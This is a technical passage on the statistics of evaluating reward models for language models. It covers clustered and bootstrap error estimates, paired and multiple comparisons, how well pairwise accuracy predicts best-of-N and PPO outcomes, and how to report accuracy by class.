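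With class sampling, if the evaluator fixed the number of prompts from each subject, the first step of the bootstrap should draw prompts separately within each subject and keep those numbers. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how language models revise beliefs, does this by source, with 100 stories from one and 121 from another.

When classes are based on length, one prompt can supply pairs to several of them, so the bootstrap must resample whole prompts, each with all its pairs. Resampling each class separately would miss that a difficult prompt can lower accuracy in several classes at once. If the result should describe new prompts, the evaluator should also recalculate the class weights from the prompts in each bootstrap sample, since new prompts may bring a different mix of short and long responses. Weights that come from a fixed target mix stay the same.

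### More responses or more prompts

An average over all pairs from a sample is called a U-statistic. For one prompt with $n$ responses drawn independently from the same generator, the variance of the accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{4\zeta_1}{n}.$$

$\zeta_1$ is the variance, across responses, of the expected accuracy over all pairs that contain a given response. The variance of the accuracy estimate has the number of responses in its denominator, not the number of pairs. Doubling a large pool of responses therefore roughly halves the estimate's variance, even though the number of pairs roughly quadruples.

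Huang calculated what happens if an analyst treats overlapping pairs as independent. In a simple model, each unit is randomly 0 or 1, and the analyst estimates how often two units match. With 40 units and 780 pairs, the supposed 95% interval contained the correct value only 30.7% of the time. With 160 units and 12,720 pairs, this fell to 15.7%, because the interval narrowed much faster than the estimate improved. Intervals that accounted for shared units contained the correct value 92.8% to 94.0% of the time. On a real leaderboard of 134 coding systems, intervals that accounted for sharing were 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide as the one that assumed independence. The same mathematics applies when the units are independently written responses instead of leaderboard entries.

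The next table divides 32,000 responses among different numbers of prompts. It assumes 80% accuracy and the two invented correlations from above (0.195 for pairs that share a response and 0.03 for other pairs from the same prompt).

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Pairs | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64 | 1,008,000 | 81.9 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 496,000 | 25.8 | 0.29 |
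| 2,000 | 16 | 240,000 | 9.2 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 112,000 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 48,000 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The design with over a million pairs has the largest error. Starting from 1,000 prompts with 32 responses each, doubling the responses per prompt would lower the standard error from 0.29 to 0.25 points, while doubling the prompts would lower it to 0.20. Even unlimited responses to the same 1,000 prompts would leave a standard error of 0.22 points. The best pool size depends on the correlations, but a direct test of best-of-32 selection needs 32 responses per prompt whatever the correlations are.

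Spreading the labels over many prompts matters even more when people label each pair. With an average within-prompt correlation of 0.05, 3,000 labels spread evenly over 1,000 prompts have a design effect of 1.1, so the standard error is 5% above the naive one, which treats the labels as independent. If the 3,000 labels come from 100 prompts, the design effect is 2.45 and the standard error is 57% above the naive one.

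### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Two reward models tested on the same pairs tend to be less accurate on the same prompts, and comparing the models prompt by prompt can remove this shared variation. The evaluator subtracts model B's accuracy from model A's on each prompt, then calculates the clustered standard error of the differences. In the bootstrap, the evaluator uses the same resampled prompts for both models and records the difference in accuracy for each resample.

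If $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$ are the clustered standard errors of the two models and $c$ is the correlation between their prompt accuracies, the standard error of the difference in their prompt averages is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2c\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Suppose models A and B each have a standard error of 0.29 points, the correlation between their scores is 0.6, and A leads by 0.6 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 0.41 for the difference and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.4. Accounting for the pairing lowers the standard error to 0.26 and narrows the interval to 0.1 to 1.1, which excludes zero and is evidence that A is better.

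Kirin compared two small networks in this way, one that processes both replies together and one that scores them separately. Their accuracies on 8,000 pairs were 65.6% and 64.9%, each with an interval about two points wide. The interval for the difference was narrower, from 0.0 to 1.4 points. Kirin had decided in advance to claim an advantage only if the whole interval was above zero, and to rule out an advantage of more than one point only if the whole interval was below one. The interval met neither condition, so Kirin reported the comparison as unresolved. Kirin resampled individual pairs, but an evaluator with many pairs per prompt should resample prompts.

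McNemar's test is a common alternative that uses only the pairs on which exactly one model is right. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives its statistic as

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs that only the first model gets right and $c$ now stands for the number that only the second gets right. If these are 60 and 40, the statistic is 3.61, just under the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test assumes independent pairs, so it suits an evaluation with one pair per prompt but not one with 496.

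Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts such a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about $7.85\,s^2/\delta^2$ prompts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences per prompt. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, $s$ is about 8.1 points, so detecting a one-point difference takes roughly 520 prompts.

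These methods compare two finished models. A comparison of two training methods must also allow for the random seed, since retraining the same model with a different seed can change its accuracy. *Poolwise* (2026), another evaluation of reward models, therefore resamples both the prompts and its five training seeds, using the same draw for every condition. Five seeds are very few, and *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives for reward models, uses only three.

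### Small classes

For a small class, the number of prompts matters more than the number of pairs. A class with 400 pairs from 12 prompts has only 12 clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small below that.

The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used it with 20 clusters to study how often language models gave harmful answers. For one effect, the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance alone) was 0.025 in the ordinary test but 0.18 in the bootstrap, because some resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers.

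Even without clustering, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets all 20 pairs in a class right, this interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%, or a Bayesian one. In their simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every sample size.

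A rough shortcut is to divide the number of pairs by the design effect before calculating the Wilson interval. For example, 120 pairs from 20 prompts with a design effect of 1.8 count as about 67 pairs. If the model gets 90% right, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%, compared with 83% to 94% without the correction.

Clustering by prompt also doesn't account for the choice of generators. A result for new generators should apply to language models that nobody has tested yet, but the tests by Hong and colleagues included only four new ones. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, developed a standard error for data such as conflicts between pairs of countries. It allows any two pairs that share a member to be correlated. In their simulations, it was reliable with about 50 to 100 members. With only four generators, it is better to report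 each one's result than to claim a margin of error for new generators.

### Many comparisons at once

Comparing two models on each of 12 classes gives 12 chances to find a spurious difference. If the models are equally good in every class and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Five models form ten pairings, which makes 120 comparisons, about six of which would be significant by chance.

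Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairings. At least one test was significant in 19.2% of the simulations. This is below the 26% expected from independent tests, because the pairings share models. On real results from six language models, 5 of 15 differences were significant before correction and 3 afterwards.

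The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, where k is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two differences are significant, and the procedure stops at the third because 0.03 exceeds 0.025.

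The p-values must also account for clustering. *MuSeToM* computes them by randomly swapping the results of the two sides being compared, keeping each story's results together. An evaluator can do the same with two reward models by independently deciding for each prompt, with probability 1/2, whether to swap the models' results on all its pairs. After 99,999 rounds, the p-value is $(b+1)/100{,}000$, where $b$ is now the number of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed difference.

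The correction has to include every comparison the evaluator examined, not just the interesting ones. The Python library *evalci* (2026) therefore applies it to all pairings of models, including those within subsets of a benchmark. The library also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. This method is probably better for a first search for possible weaknesses across many classes. To decide between two models, the evaluator should choose the few classes that matter before looking at the results and apply Holm's method to those.

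Rankings of many models need a similar check. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) draws one set of prompts in each bootstrap round, scores and ranks every model on it, and reports how often each model keeps its rank. For reward models, the evaluator can do this separately in each class, because a model may rank first overall in nearly every round but still change rank often in a class with few prompts.

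## Which pair classes predict results in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

A developer who chooses the most accurate reward model expects it to select better responses or train a better language model. Several research groups have tested this by using different reward models in the same way and comparing their accuracies with the results. Overall, accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well and reinforcement learning results less reliably. How well it predicts either depends on the pairs in the test set.

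### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In an early controlled test, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and treated the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 combinations.

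The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench. They then used each reward model for best-of-N selection with 1,280 responses per prompt, and for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. To compare the results, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each reward model achieved:

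$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

$J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting language model, $\pi$ is the result of using the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the result of using the gold standard directly. If the gold standard would raise the average from 1.0 to 3.0 and the reward model raises it to 2.5, the ratio is $(2.5 - 1.0)/(3.0 - 1.0) = 0.75$.

Spearman's correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N selection and 0.610 for PPO, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. The most accurate reward model often didn't give the best result. Wen and colleagues scored the choice of the most accurate model 1 if it led to the best policy (the language model that results from training), ½ for the second best, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The average score under PPO was 0.517, about the same as always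 coming second. A random choice among nine models would average 0.31.

The PPO correlation also seems unstable. In a follow-up that varied the penalty for drifting, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.484 without a penalty, but the same setting gave 0.610 in the main experiment. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.669. The ten reward models are unusually alike, since they differ only in their label errors. In another follow-up, accuracy predicted best-of-N results noticeably less well for reward models trained on different portions of the data than for models of different sizes.

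### Which pairs predicted the results

Wen and colleagues then changed the test pairs and checked how well the new accuracies predicted the results. In one experiment, they ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then paired a better response from one part of the ranking with a worse response from another. Pairs of middle-ranked and low-ranked responses predicted best-of-N results best, whereas pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses predicted PPO results best. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO changing the language model more. As the language model's responses move up the gold ranking during training, the reward model increasingly has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

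Accuracy on pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses best predicted PPO results, so a developer planning a PPO run should look at it separately rather than rely on an accuracy that weights all pairs equally. Suppose a pool of 32 responses has 8 high-ranked, 16 middle-ranked and 8 low-ranked ones (invented numbers). Of its 496 pairs, 128 compare a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one, and another 128 compare a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one. Equal weighting therefore gives 74% of the weight to pairs outside the high–middle class. The equally weighted accuracy still measures how often the model orders a random pair correctly. The finding comes from only ten closely related reward models, so it is too early to turn it into exact weights.

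The subject of the pairs also mattered. The next table shows Spearman correlations between accuracy on one RewardBench subject and results on the same or another subject.

| Results on | Best-of-N, accuracy on same subject | Best-of-N, best other subject | PPO, accuracy on same subject | PPO, best other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (hard chat) | 0.349 | 0.611 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.682 | 0.655 (safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (safety) |
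| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.610 | 0.343 (hard chat) | 0.145 | 0.313 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (hard chat) | 0.533 | 0.521 (hard chat) |

For best-of-N selection in mathematics, only accuracy on mathematics was much use for predicting results. In chat, accuracy on the hard pairs predicted results better than accuracy on the ordinary ones, probably because most ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench are so easy that the models score almost the same on them. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted results in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts affect each other during PPO training, which would weaken the link between accuracy and results within a subject.

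Building the test set only from responses by the language model that would later be optimized did not consistently help. It gave correlations of 0.644 for best-of-N selection and 0.648 for PPO, compared with 0.753 and 0.610 for the original RewardBench pairs. Responses from Vicuna 7B, an older model, gave 0.703 and 0.527. Shang and colleagues weighted pairs by their probability under the language model, also with mixed results.

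Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the average correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N selection and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between two-response test sets (±0.039 and ±0.047), so a two-response set can easily have a higher correlation than a five-response set by chance. The clearer benefit is that the correlation varied less than half as much between five-response sets.

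Part of the gain comes from having more data. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses constant, more responses per prompt still generally worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they simulated annotators who could make only a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses helped somewhat for best-of-N selection and brought no significant advantage for PPO. Small pools of four to eight responses, which also gave low standard errors in the earlier illustration, therefore seem sensible when people provide the labels.

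### When equally accurate models give different results

Suppose again that a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance of the quality and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error. If selection raises the average score by some amount, it raises the true quality by only a share $d$ of that amount. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship between $d$ and the accuracy $a$ numerically, but under these assumptions it also has a simple formula:

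$$d=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma^2}=\sin^2\!\Big(\pi\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of the apparent improvement is real. The share rises to 50% at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

If all errors were like this, accuracy alone would determine the result. But in the experiments, some reward models were far from the predicted curve. As selection became stronger, the gold reward barely fell with one gold standard but fell noticeably with another for nearly all the reward models, even though some combinations of reward model and gold standard had similar accuracies. Rare responses with undeservedly high scores could explain this, since they hardly affect pairwise accuracy but are often selected when N is large.

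### Accurate models that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences, which accuracy ignores. Suppose a policy gives two responses, A and B, with equal probability, and A is better. One reward model scores them 2.0 and 0, and another scores them 0.1 and 0. Both models are 100% accurate. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of A against B, and $p$ is the probability of A, the expected reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate

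$$p(1-p)\,(r_A-r_B).$$

This is 0.5 for the first model and 0.025 for the second, so the second pushes the policy towards A only a twentieth as strongly. Multiplying all the second model's scores by 20 would solve the problem here, and developers often put rewards on a common scale. But rescaling may not help if most of the spread in a model's scores is between fluent responses and gibberish that the policy almost never writes.

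Razin and colleagues measure the useful spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

An evaluator with an on-policy pool can compute the score variance without gold labels, as half the average squared score difference over all pairs.

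In reinforcement learning, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −⅓. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and strength of the training update) is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly during training. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that orders almost every pair incorrectly but makes training fast because it scores one good response far above all the others. These models are extreme cases, and the result does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Best-of-N selection does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly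 accurate reward model is always optimal there.

In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, ArmoRM supplied the gold reward, and the policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores, compressed without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

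| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line) between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.834. The correlation between accuracy and the gain was −0.283 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.507 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940. During the first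 couple of passes, one of the trained models raised the gold reward more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. But in longer runs, gains from the trained models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial. Accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance rank the five ordinary models in the same order, so this experiment can't be used to determine which of the two matters more for models of this kind. Accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks them in nearly the reverse order. An evaluator who relied on it would have picked the model with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses.

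Testing on the policy's own responses clearly helps here, whereas it had no consistent benefit in the flipped-label experiment. The reward models probably explain the difference. Wen and colleagues' models differed only in the amount of label noise, which should affect their accuracy on every generator's responses. Razin and colleagues' models had trained on different generators, so their ranking depends on which generator wrote the test responses. The second situation is more realistic, because developers usually choose among reward models with different training data. In that situation, covering the population better should make accuracy a better predictor of results.

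Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains did not carry over to the gold reward. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the policy.

### How the design of a test changes its predictions

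Over-optimization occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward while its true quality lags behind or falls. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied which test designs predict it. They used 14 public reward models and problems from the mathematics dataset MATH500, where a correct answer is an unambiguous gold label. For each reward model, they compared its best-of-N curve $g$ with the gold curve $f$ as N grew to 1,024:

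$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ measures the distance from the starting model, and $k$ is its largest value. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Kim and colleagues found that $\gamma$ strongly predicted both best-of-64 and PPO results, but measuring it takes over 500,000 model runs for each reward model. They therefore compared 16 designs that need less computation. The table shows how well six of these predicted $\gamma$ for two language models, measured by $r^2$, the squared Pearson correlation.

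| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style versions of one response | 0.214 | 0.068 |
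| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that comparing one correct solution with several incorrect ones predicted policy results strongly, while RewardBench's mathematics pairs predicted them only weakly. The human solutions in RewardBench's pairs average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can tell them apart by length. Responses from several generators predicted results much better than style variants of a single response, which mostly repeat the same mistake.

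The last three designs count a prompt as correct only if every correct response scores above every incorrect one. This rule predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results less well. Averaging over all the pairs worked better for PPO, where the reward model's smaller distinctions also affect training. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing a benchmark only to match $\gamma$. The best design for predicting PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 for those results, while a design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had only 0.74 for PPO. With 14 reward models, a difference this large could be due to chance, but the warning is reasonable because $\gamma$ itself comes from best-of-N selection.

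They then tried a design with three correct and three incorrect responses on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 selection. In code, the design predicted results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, but its $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

### Tests on public reward models

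Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of best-of-N selection, using 113 reward models on seven tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' average results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality predicted the results best. The mathematics domain was especially informative about mathematics and programming tasks. Focus and Ties predicted less because none of the seven tasks directly tests those skills.

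Their PPO results look very different. They trained the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and evaluated it on nine tasks. Weak reward models generally led to worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to almost equally good results, so a higher score in this range did not help a developer choose between them.

Some high-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. They were built from a different language model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Results also dropped when a reward model had trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Low reward variance on the policy's responses might be one reason, but the researchers attribute the failures more generally to these mismatches. They found the same contrast between best-of-N and PPO results on other benchmarks. *RRC* reports a similar gap between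 ranking responses and training a policy in its comparison of generative and scalar reward models.

For PPE, Frick and colleagues asked people to judge the trained policies. For each of 8,000 prompts, nine reward models scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and a lower-ranked response became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and three unmodified ones.

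The best of the nine trained models had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the final scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in PPE was almost unrelated to the final scores.

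Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that the policy can exploit any weak area during training. That is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish these correlations. The 95% interval for 0.77 is about 0.22 to 0.95. The experiment used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, so it provides little evidence about how well a reward model scores the new responses that appear during PPO.

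*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends these tests to individual users' preferences. It contains 2,830 pairs in which one response satisfies a particular user's criteria and the other is designed to ignore them. Human annotators rated the preferred responses at least 4.8 out of 5 on these criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses were still generally good, but scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% in its best category. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads many general benchmarks, scored between 66.6% and 71.9%.

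Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than earlier benchmarks. However, they judged the resulting responses by the same kind of personal criteria that define the test pairs, which favours their benchmark. PPE has a similar overlap, since its best predictor of the outcome of a human vote was accuracy on other human votes. These results are a reason to choose gold labels that match how people will judge the finished system. They don't imply that personal preferences or Arena votes would predict success in mathematics.

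### Accuracy as a screen and direct tests of the policy

Malik and colleagues call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for strong results in reinforcement learning, and the evidence mostly supports this. Low accuracy on relevant pairs is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a lead of a few points among good models is weak evidence of which will train the better policy. The experiments of Razin and colleagues are a reason to check reward variance as well, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has scored an on-policy pool.

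Testing the trained policy directly removes the need to predict its performance, but a full training run is expensive. Wen and colleagues also point out that one can't tell from a bad result whether the reward model or the training process was at fault. Kim and colleagues add that results depend on the algorithm, the computing budget and the training settings. Changing any of these might therefore change which reward model does better.

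These objections hardly apply to best-of-N selection, which involves no training. If the evaluator already has 32 scored responses to each prompt and a gold label for each response, they can simply look up the label of the highest-scoring one, so there is no good reason to predict that result from pairwise accuracy.

For reinforcement learning, combining offline measures with short training runs seems best. The evaluator can use accuracy on the policy's own responses, especially on high–middle pairs, to discard weak candidates, and reward variance to flag those likely to train the policy slowly. The developer can then train the policy briefly with each of the two or three remaining reward models, using the same settings and several random seeds, and judge the results with gold labels that none of the reward models supplied. If the leading reward model has a different lineage from the policy,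 Malik and colleagues recommend copying its training recipe instead of using the finished model. The developer would then train a new reward model from the policy's own starting point and test it.

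## Reporting accuracy class by class

Park and Marcotte asked for one published result per class of protein pairs. Readers who want to apply the results of a reward-model evaluation to their own mix of pairs also need the class weights, the rule that defines each class, the margins of error and the source of the gold labels.

### What the report should contain

In an invented evaluation, the description of the test could read as follows:

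- Population: every pair among six responses to each of 4,000 prompts that users sent in September, except gold ties. Each response comes from a different generator, and five of the six generators also wrote responses in the training data. All pairs count equally.
- Labels: five people judged each sampled pair and could vote for a tie. A response with at least three votes is the better one, and any other pair is a gold tie. Two people gave the same verdict 62% of the time.
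- Quality gap: a pair is "clear" if the better response got four or five votes, and "close" if it got exactly three.
- Ties and order: gold ties made up 11% of the sampled pairs. Equal scores from the reward model count as half correct. The order of the responses has no effect, because the model scores each one separately.
- Training overlap: a search for shared runs of 13 words matched 10% of the prompts to the training data, but none of the responses.
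- Intervals: 95% Wilson intervals with a design effect of 1.1.

Agreement of 62% is realistic for human preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* cites about 63% for HH-RLHF.

Some published papers handle individual items on this list well. *VR-Thinker* (2025), which presents a reward model for generated video, gives accuracy both with and without tied pairs. *ReflectRM* (2026) reports positional consistency, which measures whether a classifier still prefers the same response when the order is swapped. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports every setting of its search for training overlap, including the severity score at which it removes an example, so others could repeat the check.

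### A full table and how to read it

The evaluator in the example sampled pairs separately from each overlap group and learned the quality gap from the votes. All the numbers are invented.

| Training overlap | Quality gap | Class weight | Pairs (prompts) | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt seen | Clear | 8% | 88 (52) | 95% | 88–98% |
| Prompt seen | Close | 2% | 22 (19) | 68% | 46–84% |
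| New prompt, known generators | Clear | 36% | 660 (430) | 92% | 90–94% |
| New prompt, known generators | Close | 24% | 440 (320) | 74% | 70–78% |
| New prompt, one new generator | Clear | 12% | 440 (320) | 88% | 84–91% |
| New prompt, one new generator | Close | 18% | 660 (430) | 58% | 54–62% |
| New prompt, both responses from new generators | Any | 0% | 0 | Untested | |
| All pairs | | 100% | 2,310 (1,155) | 80.8% | 79–83% |

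The 95% in the top line is the best result, but it covers only 8% of the population. The second line has only 22 pairs, too few to tell whether the model is guessing or does better here than on any other close pairs. A difference from the 74% two lines below would have to be about 27 points for the evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which is about fairness between groups of people, recommends reporting this kind of minimum detectable difference along with group sizes and intervals. It also recommends treating a group that is too small for a conclusion as unresolved rather than concluding that it has no problem.

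On new prompts with known generators, the model scores 92% on clear pairs and 74% on close ones. With a new generator, accuracy drops by 4 points on clear pairs and by 16 on close pairs, to 58%. This last group contains 18% of the pairs and accounts for 7.6 of the 19.2 points that the model loses to errors (0.18 × 42). If its accuracy rose to 74%, overall accuracy would rise by 2.9 points. Perfect accuracy in the second line would add only 0.6.

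Label noise doesn't easily explain the difference between the 58% and the 74% that the model gets on close pairs between known generators. On every close pair in both groups, exactly three of the five annotators chose the better response, so the average annotator agrees with the gold label only 60% of the time. Noisy labels might still partly explain why the 58% is low.

Crossing the two properties also keeps readers from attributing too much of a drop in accuracy to new generators. A table by overlap alone would give 84.8% for pairs with known generators and 70.0% for pairs with a new one, a drop of 14.8 points. However, 60% of the pairs with a new generator are close, compared with 40% of the pairs with known generators. If only 40% of the new-generator pairs were close, accuracy on them would be 76.0%, so about 6 points of the drop come from the harder mix.

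The total accuracy of 80.8% depends on the class weights. If the shares of clear and close pairs stay the same, a developer who only compares known generators on new prompts should expect about 84.8%, and one who compares a newly released model with them should expect about 70.0%. A developer who wants best-of-N selection with the new model alone needs the accuracy on pairs where that model wrote both responses, which is listed as untested. Such pairs make up 100% of that developer's comparisons but 0% of this population, because each generator wrote only one response per prompt.

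If part of a reader's population is untested, the table still bounds the model's overall accuracy. If $u$ is the untested share and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy lies between $(1-u)a$ and $(1-u)a+u$. For example, if half the pairs are untested and the model scores 70% on the other half, its overall accuracy is between 35% and 85%.

### Choosing a summary

| Summary | Value in the example | Question it answers |
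|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 80.8% | How often is the model right on a random pair from this population? |
| Plain mean over tested classes | 79.2% | How often would it be right if the six classes were equally common? |
| Worst tested class | 58% | How low could accuracy fall if only the mix of these classes changed? |

*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), a study of methods that make vision-language models faster by discarding parts of the image data, publishes both unweighted and weighted means over easy, medium and hard examples and notes that they "answer different questions". The weighted mean keeps the mix of difficulties within each dataset but gives every dataset the same weight, so it isn't an average over all examples either.

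The plain mean depends on how finely the evaluator divides the classes. Suppose the evaluator splits the class of clear pairs between known generators into four classes by subject, and the model scores 92% on each. The plain mean rises from 79.2% to 83.4%, although neither the model nor the pairs have changed. The population-weighted mean stays at 80.8%. A plain mean is still reasonable for a general benchmark with no particular use in mind, provided the classes are fixed.

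Reporting accuracy on the worst class is useful when the mix of classes is unpredictable or when errors in one class are especially harmful. But the worst class tends to look worse than it is, because the lowest of many noisy results is often low partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten classes, and each class has 50 independent pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 71%. Reports should therefore exclude small classes when choosing the worst one, and include a confidence interval for its accuracy.

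### Keeping the number of classes small

Crossing five overlap classes, three quality gaps, three length classes and four subjects gives 180 cells, or about 17 pairs per cell with 3,000 labels. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of properties to cross. For reward models, crossing two properties and reporting the others one at a time is probably enough.

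The evaluator should fix the classes before seeing any results, even if they turn out to be less informative than expected. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 language models on questions about Indian financial regulations, with difficulty labels based on the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of the models. The study kept the labels and reported the mismatch as a limitation. Redrawing the classes afterwards would have produced a neater table, but partly by fitting the classes to chance results.

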